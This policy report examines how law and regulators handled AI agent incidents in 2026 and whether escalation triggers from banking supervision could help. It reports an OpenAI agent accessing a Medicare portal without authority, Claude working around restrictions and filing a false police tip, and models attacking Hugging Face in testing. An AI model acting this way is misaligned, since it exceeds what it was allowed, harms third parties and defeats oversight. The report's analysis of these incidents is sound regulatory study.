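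On the day of the disclosure, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had retrieved both public and non-public files. It also wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The agent also accessed three other systems that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor but the incident unacceptable.

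### Why nobody charged OpenAI

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authority. The offence does not specify any kind of software, and it applies if the effects occur in Australia, wherever the offender is. A person counts as causing the access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. Engineers who gave an unguarded agent a task on the live internet could well meet that causation requirement.

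The difficulty is that prosecutors have to prove the offender intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff intended only to get some research on medical spending. The agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit the offence either.

Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) records calls for a prosecution, and in late September officials left that possibility open. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that a law-enforcement response and new legislation were both under consideration. By 10 November, the Guardian had reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether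 this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

OpenAI also does not seem to have broken a duty to report. Australian law mainly places these duties on the organisation that suffers an attack. An operator of critical infrastructure must report attacks on its own systems, and an organisation that holds personal information must notify people if a breach is likely to do them serious harm. OpenAI was the source of the breach, and it had apparently taken nobody's personal information. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a further power that officials were considering in December 2025, which would have forced third parties to quickly disclose any breach involving Medicare numbers and similar identifiers. That power would have applied to companies that lose data, so it would not have covered OpenAI either.

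### What Australia proposed in November

In its *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate, and what AI firms should have to report. The December plan had expected existing law to answer similar questions. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported five days later that ministers had also ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems. This was the quickest practical response, and it needed no new law.

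On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated regulator for AI safety. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) treats the regulator as a direct response to the breach. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that break safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents to the government quickly. The government is also considering requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

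Ministers thus abandoned the main position of the December plan after eleven months, and less than eight weeks after they learned of the breach. That is fast compared with the response to buy-now-pay-later credit. But by the stricter measure, which dates a decision from the legislation, the decision lag has not ended. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The recommendation on reporting is that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme. A developer whose agent broke into another portal in December 2026 would have had the same legal duties as OpenAI had in June.

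### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". This timing suggests that Anthropic discovered the tip and warned the police around September. Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

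In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. The law covers letters, telephone calls and web forms. But whether someone has broken it depends on what they knew, and probably nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it. Much like the Australian offence, the law is worded broadly enough for any technology but assumes a human author.

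Anthropic itself made the main change, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a substantial step, and no authority had ordered it.

California's reporting law binds both Anthropic and OpenAI and was in force throughout. Neither the tip nor the Medicare breach seems to have met its definition of a critical incident, because nobody died or was hurt and the losses were tiny. If the system had not filtered out the tip, detectives might have spent weeks on it or questioned an innocent person, and the state's emergency office would still have had no right to a report.

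### The Information Commissioner's enquiries

Britain's data protection law avoids the problem with intention. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the data's "controller", and must process it lawfully, fairly and securely whether or not it meant any harm. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, has therefore been able to say plainly that the law covers agents. *Innovation opportunities*, part of the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, calls compliance "a minimum threshold" for everyone who develops or deploys them. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the same report's view that organisations remain responsible for what their AI does with data.

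Incidents in the summer tested this position. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, some of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* describes the alarm among Australian academics. By 8 October the ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. It has not published the dates of its letters, so its exact response time is uncertain, but it was under three months in the Hugging Face case.

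Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed or promised to change how they use personal data to train models and how they handle people's rights over their data. These changes came out of a supervision programme that began in 2025 with eleven companies (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO paused the programme for the eleventh company, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok. It secured the other ten companies' changes and commitments without a penalty, which is how supporters of principles-based regulation say it should work.

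In the same announcement, the ICO said it thinks current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law at all, and that it has raised the problem with the government. Data protection law therefore covers AI so completely that the leading developers may be unable to comply with it. If so, the ICO can negotiate improvements, but it can hardly enforce the law strictly without stopping the industry.

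The ICO is still collecting evidence on agents. Its call for evidence ran from 8 October to 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a non-binding 37-page document with six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawful processing. Under each theme, the ICO sets out its reading of the law and asks how firms manage in practice. One open question is who counts as the controller when a developer, a business and a user all have some influence over an agent.

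The answers will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law. In *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, Slaughter and May expected the code during 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports a warning that the ICO "will intervene" where organisations expose people to avoidable harm.

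Data protection law also covers only personal data. If the Medicare breach had happened to a British website that publishes health statistics, and the agent had again read only program files and settings, the ICO would have had little to enforce. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 would have applied, but it too requires intent and knowledge. Britain would probably have ended up where Australia did, with an obvious intrusion and nobody clearly liable.

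### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

Financial authorities reacted much faster to a new capability in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had already discussed the model with US officials. It withheld the model from general release and gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their own software first.

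| Date in 2026 | Response | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve meet the heads of large banks in Washington | 0 |
| 12 April | The Financial Times reports urgent talks between the Bank of England, the FCA, the Treasury and Britain's cyber security agency | 5 |
| 13 April | The AI Security Institute publishes its own tests of the model | 6 |
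| 15 May | The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issue a joint statement to firms | 38 |
| September | The FCA publishes observations on frontier AI and cyber-attacks | About 150 |

The Institute's tests gave the British authorities better evidence than a company's own claims. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June, the research group Epoch AI published a more measured review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but concluded that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

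No regulator had to write a new rule, because British banks were already under operational resilience rules, which are technology-neutral and mostly about outcomes. A firm has to identify its important services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and be able to stay within those limits in a severe but plausible event. A wave of AI-assisted attacks is such an event, and the joint statement told firms to prepare for one, for example by fixing flaws faster.

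This case is good evidence for existing law. The hazard threatened firms that supervisors already knew, the firms' existing duties covered it, and the supervisors heard about it before criminals had the model. None of these conditions held in the Medicare case. A hospital or small software company that relied on the same vulnerable code had no supervisor to call it to a meeting.

The speed also depended on Anthropic. The authorities could tell banks to strengthen their defences, but neither the Federal Reserve nor the FCA had any power over the model's release. Anthropic chose to hold it back and decided who got early access. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the partners it named at the start. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone. Anthropic's decision to wait gave banks those nine weeks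 to prepare. A competitor with a similar model could have released it immediately, which would have made a meeting on the first day much less useful.

### The argument for enforcing the law that exists

On one reading of these events, the law was adequate and the authorities were timid, because the conduct in each case was already unlawful. Breaking into a government computer is a crime in every country discussed here, and so is lying to the police. A company that lets a powerful tool act freely on the internet can be responsible for the result, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be. In March 2026 the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the competition authority agreed in a joint paper that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to AI agents.

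Criminal law also offers a possible way around the apparent lack of intention. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a court can treat a company as having intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions, but they could have argued that engineers contributed substantially to the breach by running an unguarded agent on the live internet, and that OpenAI's culture tolerated the risk of intrusion. OpenAI would have contested every part of that argument. A judgment either way would have clarified other developers' legal position, which the Italian case against ChatGPT never did.

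Supporters of this view can add that new statutes take years and may become outdated. An offence drafted for the agents of 2026 might fit those of 2029 as poorly as Britain's Online Safety Act fitted Grok. Repairing the websites also protects them against human hackers. No court has ruled that existing law fails to cover these incidents, so a legislature that acts now would be filling an unproven gap.

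### The argument that there are gaps

On the other reading, the conduct was wrongful, and the question is who was liable for it. An old American case shows why that is hard to answer. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to disable them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, which he did. With an autonomous agent, there may be no person who intended even the access, in which case prosecutors could not rely on the reasoning that convicted Morris.

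The US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the main American hacking statute to the operators of AI agents, according to a news article by Jordan Mills (2026), *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. In Australia, the review's eighth recommendation is that officials consider an offence of "failure to prevent" harm by an AI model. It would apply when the company responsible for developing a harmful model "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

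Australia already uses this approach for foreign bribery. Under a law in force since September 2024, a company commits an offence if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company's managers knew about the bribe.

| Law | Whom it binds | What must be proved | On the Medicare facts |
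|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access offence | Anyone | Intention and knowledge | Doubtful against OpenAI |
| Duty to notify data breaches | Whoever holds the personal information | Likely serious harm to people | Apparently no personal information taken |
| Duty to report attacks on infrastructure | The operator of the infrastructure | An incident affecting it | Would not bind the intruder |
| Negligence | Anyone who owes a duty of care | Carelessness and loss | Loss small, mostly the cost of repairs |
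| Proposed "failure to prevent" offence | AI developers | Harm, and a lack of reasonable steps | Would turn on OpenAI's safeguards |

The proposed offence names a technology but sets a broad standard, "reasonable steps", so it is a principle aimed at one industry. Like any principle, it will be hard to interpret, because nobody yet knows how much monitoring is reasonable for a company that runs billions of agent tasks.

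Even where existing law applies, its penalties are weak. The Australian access offence carries a maximum of two years in prison, which converts to a fine of roughly A$200,000 for a company, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Bot Mutiny quotes Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, who argues of AI companies that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" and wants the people in charge of them to be criminally liable.

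The gap in reporting is easier to show than the gap in liability because it doesn't depend on how a court would interpret an offence. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia, and apparently broke no law by waiting. A three-day reporting deadline would have shortened that delay by at least 26 days. It would not have sped up discovery of the breach, and might have slowed it, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly.

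Liability could correct that incentive, but it also gives companies a reason to conceal incidents. Suppose a company would pay a penalty of 20 for an incident it reports, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering one it conceals. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty for concealment is above 200. If the law reduced the penalty for a reported incident to 2, the penalty for concealment would only need to be above 20. The review's fourth recommendation seems to address this problem. It suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, on the model of Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use what a hacked organisation tells the cyber authorities.

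In 2026, existing law worked well for banks facing Mythos and gave the ICO enough authority to question developers within months. It worked poorly where an agent harmed someone outside a supervised industry and no personal data was involved. There is a strong case for a reporting duty in those situations, and it would be inexpensive. The case for a new offence is weaker until someone has tried prosecuting under existing ones, but a government could reasonably decide not to wait for a more damaging breach to test them.

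## How escalation triggers work and how they have performed in banking

The authorities that dealt with the agent incidents of 2026 largely decided for themselves when to act. An escalation trigger limits that discretion by setting in advance a condition that, once met, requires a specified regulatory step. American bank supervisors have worked under such triggers since the early 1990s, including through a crisis in which more than 300 banks failed, so banking is a good place to check whether triggers work.

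### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a seaside town wants to close its beach whenever the water is unsafe. It has to settle seven things.

| Part | At the beach | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Bacteria in a water sample | Officials argue about what "unsafe" means |
| Threshold | A fixed count per 100 ml | They argue about whether today's count is high |
| Who measures | The town's laboratory | A hotel with rooms to fill takes the samples |
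| Required step | The town closes the beach | A high count leads only to a meeting |
| Deadline | Noon the next day | People swim while officials deliberate |
| Override | The health officer, in writing, for one day at a time | Nobody can correct a spoiled sample, or anybody can stop a closure |
| Reset | Two clean samples in a row | The beach opens and shuts with every reading |

This trigger is automatic because the beach closes unless the health officer intervenes. Under guided discretion, a high count would require the town to consider closing the beach and explain its decision, but the beach would stay open until the town closed it. Most automatic triggers also allow some override, so the practical difference is what happens when nobody makes a decision.

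Indicators also differ in timing. Heavy rain that washes sewage into the sea is a leading indicator because it comes before the harm. The number of swimmers with stomach infections is a lagging indicator. It is better evidence that the water was unsafe, but it is available only after swimmers have fallen ill.

### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s and early 1990s, American supervisors had wide discretion over troubled banks and preferred to work with them informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. In testimony on these cases, also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37. It recommended a "tripwire" system that would compel regulators to act.

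Congress adopted part of this idea in December 1991 as "prompt corrective action". Supervisors place each bank in one of five categories according to its capital, and the compulsory measures get harsher as capital falls. The thresholds below applied during the 2008 crisis.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
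| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No special measures |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | or below 4% | A recovery plan and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | or below 3% | At least one stronger measure from a statutory list |
| Critically undercapitalised | Any | 2% or less | Closure, normally within 90 days |

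A bank has to meet every ratio, including a third that the table omits, to stay in the upper categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the example of a fast-growing bank that is undercapitalised because its capital equals only 3.5% of its total assets, even though it equals 9% of its risk-weighted assets.

The statute, *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* of the U.S. Code, then sets out the steps. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. A bank that becomes undercapitalised must generally submit a plan to restore its capital within 45 days, and the regulator must generally rule on the plan within another 60 days. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its average assets from one quarter to the next, and it normally can't open branches or start new lines of business. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to a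 limit, until the bank has been adequately capitalised on average during each of four consecutive quarters.

If capital keeps falling, or the bank fails to produce an acceptable plan, the regulator must impose at least one measure from a list, such as ordering the bank to sell new shares, merge, shrink or dismiss directors. Senior executives also need written approval for any bonus.

Once a bank falls to the lowest level, "critically undercapitalised", the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, in which an outside official takes control of it. The regulator can take a different action only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. This exemption lapses after 90 days unless the regulator determines again that the alternative would work better. If the bank is still critically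 undercapitalised, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is if the bank meets several financial tests and the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail.

A final trigger applies to the regulator. If a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank and release the findings on request.

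### Whether it acted too late

The 2008 crisis was the first severe test of the triggers. GAO followed every bank that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved or merged, with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
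| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |
| Total | 569 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the main purpose of the law was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the trigger, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the procedure reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

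This comparison probably understates the benefit, because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and some of those banks may have survived because of it. But for banks that reached the trigger, the procedure did little to protect the fund.

The main reason is that capital is a lagging indicator. It falls only when a bank records losses, usually some time after borrowers have stopped paying. In early 2007, bad loans already made up 1.29% of assets at the banks that would later fail, compared with 0.64% at their healthy peers. Most of those banks failed in 2009 and 2010. Of the failed banks that went through the procedure, nearly half had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters, and 40% were already in one of the two worst categories when they first entered it.

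Supervisors had often noticed the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But putting a bank on a watch list did not oblige anyone to act. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% for later failures, so supervisors learned from the early ones.

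The regulators had a partial defence. The Federal Reserve pointed out that troubled banks could hardly raise new capital in those years, whatever the procedure required. A review by the agencies' inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had implemented the law appropriately, and that the sudden downturn and the law's reliance on capital had limited its effect. GAO replied that such a law matters most in a crisis.

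GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans or how heavily it lends to one sector. The regulators broadly agreed, though the FDIC warned of unintended consequences. The CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011) records that the council, a group of American regulators, sent Congress a list of further steps to consider. The statute's categories still depend on capital, and Silicon Valley Bank was in the highest category until the week it failed.

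### The countercyclical capital buffer

After the crisis, international regulators tried a different design, in which an early-warning indicator guides a national regulator's decision but does not determine it. The countercyclical capital buffer requires banks in a country to hold extra capital when lending there has grown dangerously fast. The regulator can remove the requirement in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses without cutting back on loans.

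The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) bases the buffer on the credit-to-GDP gap. An authority adds up all lending to households and non-financial companies, divides it by annual national income (GDP), and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. If lending equals 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. The Committee's guide converts the gap, G, into a suggested buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

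- if G is below 2, the buffer is 0%;
- if G is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 0.3125 × G − 0.625;
- if G is above 10, the buffer is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 is halfway between 2 and 10, so it gives half the maximum, or 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need £1.25 billion of extra capital.

The authority doesn't have to adopt this figure, but it must calculate and publish the gap, consider it alongside other evidence and explain its decision. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, while a cut takes effect at once. Once the buffer is in force, a bank that falls short automatically faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

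### How authorities have used the guide

Authorities have largely ignored the guide. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, compared 33 countries and found that 15 had announced a buffer above zero by the end of 2019. Their decisions relied more on judgement than on rules or guides. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, find it puzzling that the credit gap does not seem crucial to the decisions it was meant to inform.

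The most recent study, *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025), covers the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. Döme and Sigmund found that neither the Basel guide nor the additional indicators recommended by the EU's risk board explained the buffers that authorities chose. The buffers were instead explained by how the country funds its bank supervisors and whether the authority had decided to keep a buffer even in normal times.

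In Döme and Sigmund's data, the guide was at zero at least three-quarters of the time and averaged 0.16%, so timid officials were not overruling a good alarm. The buffers that authorities actually set averaged 0.30%, which was stricter than the guide overall, though a few active countries account for much of the difference.

The guide stayed at zero because of how it calculates the trend. A credit boom pulls the trend up, so lending looks low by comparison for many years after the crash. The median gap in the data was about −17 points. A country with that gap would need lending to rise almost 19 points relative to trend before the guide moved off zero. The ECB (2019) also describes this weakness. Yves Schüler's *On the reference indicator for determining the Basel III countercyclical capital buffer* (Bundesbank, 2019) notes that the American gap was still strongly negative in early 2018,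 although lending had recovered.

Schüler's main concern is "inaction bias", the tendency to act too cautiously and therefore too late or not at all. A reference indicator is supposed to counter it by showing officials an uncomfortable number. But if the indicator stays low while other evidence points to danger, officials who would rather wait can cite it. Lagaria (2021) says in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union* that such a bias prevailed in the EU before the pandemic.

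Germany started too late. Its authority decided on a buffer of 0.25% in the second quarter of 2019 and gave banks their notice period, but withdrew the buffer in March 2020, before it had taken effect. Authorities across Europe cut or removed their buffers that month. Relaxing a requirement in an obvious emergency is much easier than imposing one during a boom, when banks are profitable and borrowers are happy.

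Several countries have since stopped waiting for a signal before requiring a buffer. They keep one in place in normal times and remove it in a crisis, so banks keep the extra protection if regulators fail to make a decision. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) permits this approach but does not require it.

### The case for triggers

Triggers should shorten the decision lag, and evidence from American banking supports this where the law gave supervisors the least discretion. Supervisors could keep a bank on a watch list for 631 days without acting, but once its capital fell to 2% of assets, they had 90 days to close it or justify an alternative in writing.

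Triggers can also help officials resist pressure. State regulators told to spare a local bank could point to a federal deadline. They also had a procedure to follow, even if nobody in the office had closed a bank before. FDIC officials told GAO that the deadline also gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. Of the 29 regulators, researchers and industry representatives who answered GAO's survey, 23 wanted to change the procedure, but hardly any wanted to abolish it.

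Triggers seem to protect less well against pressure when a bank is big. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive public money or extra time. When closing a bank might cause others to fail, a government will probably find a way around the trigger.

The buffer might also have worked well if authorities had followed the guide mechanically. Döme and Sigmund estimate that European banks would have built up about €289 billion of extra capital before the 2008 crisis, more than the roughly €240 billion that EU governments spent supporting financial institutions. The estimate is generous because spare capital at one bank doesn't cover losses at another, and because the Committee chose its thresholds after the crisis, using data on past crises. Authorities with the discretion they have today might also not have followed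 the guide.

### The objections

Critics say that triggers measure whatever was dangerous last time. Congress wrote prompt corrective action after a crisis in which banks had run out of capital. Regulators told GAO that early in the 2008 crisis, banks that suddenly ran out of cash often failed without triggering it. The credit gap was designed for lending booms and gave no warning of a pandemic. More general indicators can help, but they tend to be weaker. GAO built an index of how concentrated a bank's lending is in any one sector, not just in the commercial property loans behind many of the recent failures. A one-standard-deviation increase in this index raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 3.7%. The same increase in bad loans raised it to 7.8%.

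Firms can also manipulate an indicator. If a bank with $82 million of capital and $1 billion of risk-weighted assets has put off recording $10 million of losses, it reports a ratio of 8.2% and counts as adequately capitalised, although its true ratio is about 7.2%. Higher capital requirements reduce profits, which strengthens the motive to under-report risk. *Do capital requirements really reduce the riskiness of banks* (Baena, 2023) examines whether banks under-report the risk of their company loans more when buffers rise. Experience with risk models in the 2000s had already shown how much a bank can gain from a favourable estimate. Using several indicators makes manipulation harder. For instance, regulators can catch a bank that understates the riskiness of its loans by also checking its ratio of capital to total assets, though this does not expose hidden losses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*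 (Mehta, 2026) adapts the Basel approach to AI. It proposes basing safeguards on measurements over the preceding weeks or months, partly to discourage manipulation, and letting forward-looking triggers tighten them at once.

A trigger that goes off early will also go off more often by mistake. Officials can sometimes anticipate these mistakes. For example, if GDP shrinks by 4% while lending stays the same, a credit-to-GDP ratio of 150% rises to about 156%, and the Basel guide may signal a need for more capital during a recession. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* deals with this by keeping the previous quarter's figure whenever the economy has contracted over the year.

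Other false alarms are unavoidable, and how many to accept depends on how much each one costs. Suppose that 200 of 8,000 banks will fail within two years. A strict threshold catches 120 of them and wrongly flags 156 sound banks. A looser one catches 180 and wrongly flags 780, which adds 60 failing banks and 624 sound ones. The average failure after prompt corrective action cost the insurance fund $246 million. If early attention cut that by a tenth, the looser threshold would be worthwhile as long as the required step cost less than about $2 million for each additional bank flagged. A special inspection would probably cost less than that, while a ban on growth might not. An early, unreliable trigger should therefore require a cheap step that officials can easily reverse.

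The last objection is that governments rewrite triggers when they become inconvenient. The American law of 1991 originally called for a second set of triggers, based on numerical standards for a bank's asset quality and earnings. In 1994, before any crisis had tested them, Congress gave regulators considerable flexibility over these standards. GAO found that this left supervisors with about as much discretion as before 1991, and that they made little use of the power. But the capital thresholds stayed the same from 1992 until after the crisis. The objection is therefore right about the triggers that would have gone off earliest. These were also the hardest to defend, because a sound bank could set them off and regulators had no agreed way to measure some of the risks. In the 1990s, for example, regulators failed to find a reliable measure of concentrated lending.

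### A trigger inside a principles-based regime

An escalation trigger can require the regulator to examine a problem and decide what to do about it at a set point. Firms can remain under the same broad duty as before, without detailed rules on how to behave.

For example, the FCA could commit to reviewing any type of consumer loan if such lending trebled within a year, or if the Financial Ombudsman upheld an unusually high number of complaints about it two quarters in a row. The FCA would then have 60 days to announce a measure or publish its reasons for not taking one. Lenders would still have to deliver good outcomes under the Consumer Duty, and the FCA would still judge what that required. The trigger would not refer to any technology and would cover new kinds of loan without amendment.

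Buy-now-pay-later lending nearly quadrupled in 2020, so it would have met the growth condition. But the FCA already knew about it, and the long delay was in government, so a trigger that bound only the FCA would have changed little. A trigger for hazards outside the regulatory perimeter has to bind whoever can change that perimeter. To shorten the delay in this case, it would have had to require ministers to present legislation to Parliament, or explain their refusal, by a fixed date.

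American banking law already combines capital ratios with a broad standard. If a regulator finds a bank to be in an "unsafe or unsound condition", it can, after a hearing, treat the bank more strictly than its capital ratios require. The ratios set a minimum response, and the standard lets supervisors go further when the ratios don't reflect a problem. Supervisors often failed to use this discretion before 2008, so the arrangement works only if the minimum response is strong enough to matter on its own.

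The banking record suggests making the early steps automatic and modest, such as a data request, an inspection or a published assessment. Severe steps such as closing a firm or banning a product need more judgement, but the regulator should still face a deadline. Anyone who overrides a step should have to give written reasons and get a second authority's agreement, and the override should expire, as it does in American law after 90 days. Thresholds will also need to change. The regulator could replace poor indicators at a fixed review date, and having to publish its reasons would make it harder to loosen good ones quietly.

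## Escalation triggers for AI capabilities and autonomous agents

Several laws and company policies already contain escalation triggers for AI. Most depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or on what the model can do in tests. Neither changes when someone connects the model to the internet and lets it work unattended, so these triggers suit frontier models better than the agents people build from them.

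### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training ends, and outsiders can estimate it, so it is easier to check than any measure of danger. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply automatically unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

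The Act also has two ways to catch a dangerous model that needed less computing. The Commission can designate one itself, considering factors such as the model's size and number of users. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2026, can also send an alert if a simple majority agrees. But the European Commission's *Article 90* provides only that the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter. It sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to publish reasons for doing nothing, so the Commission has to do less in response to an alert than a bank regulator has to do in response to the credit gap.

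The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

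The unit's workload will grow if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, or three to eight for each of the unit's 36 staff.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold, mainly to ease the burden on their own companies. But a higher threshold would let more capable models through, because developers keep finding ways to train a given ability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, therefore suggest using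 compute as a floor. A large training run would be enough to put a model under stricter rules, though a model trained with less compute could still face them.

The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary", but sets no date and no test of necessity. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July. The Commission had also given low priority to the criteria for individually designating models that the threshold misses, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

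California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, and add a test of company size.

| Trigger | Who measures | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU: over 10²⁵ training operations | The developer | Notification within two weeks, then systemic-risk duties |
| EU: designation | The Commission | The same duties; the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months |
| EU: panel alert | The scientific panel | Nothing compulsory |
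| California: over 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Incident reports and published information about each new model |
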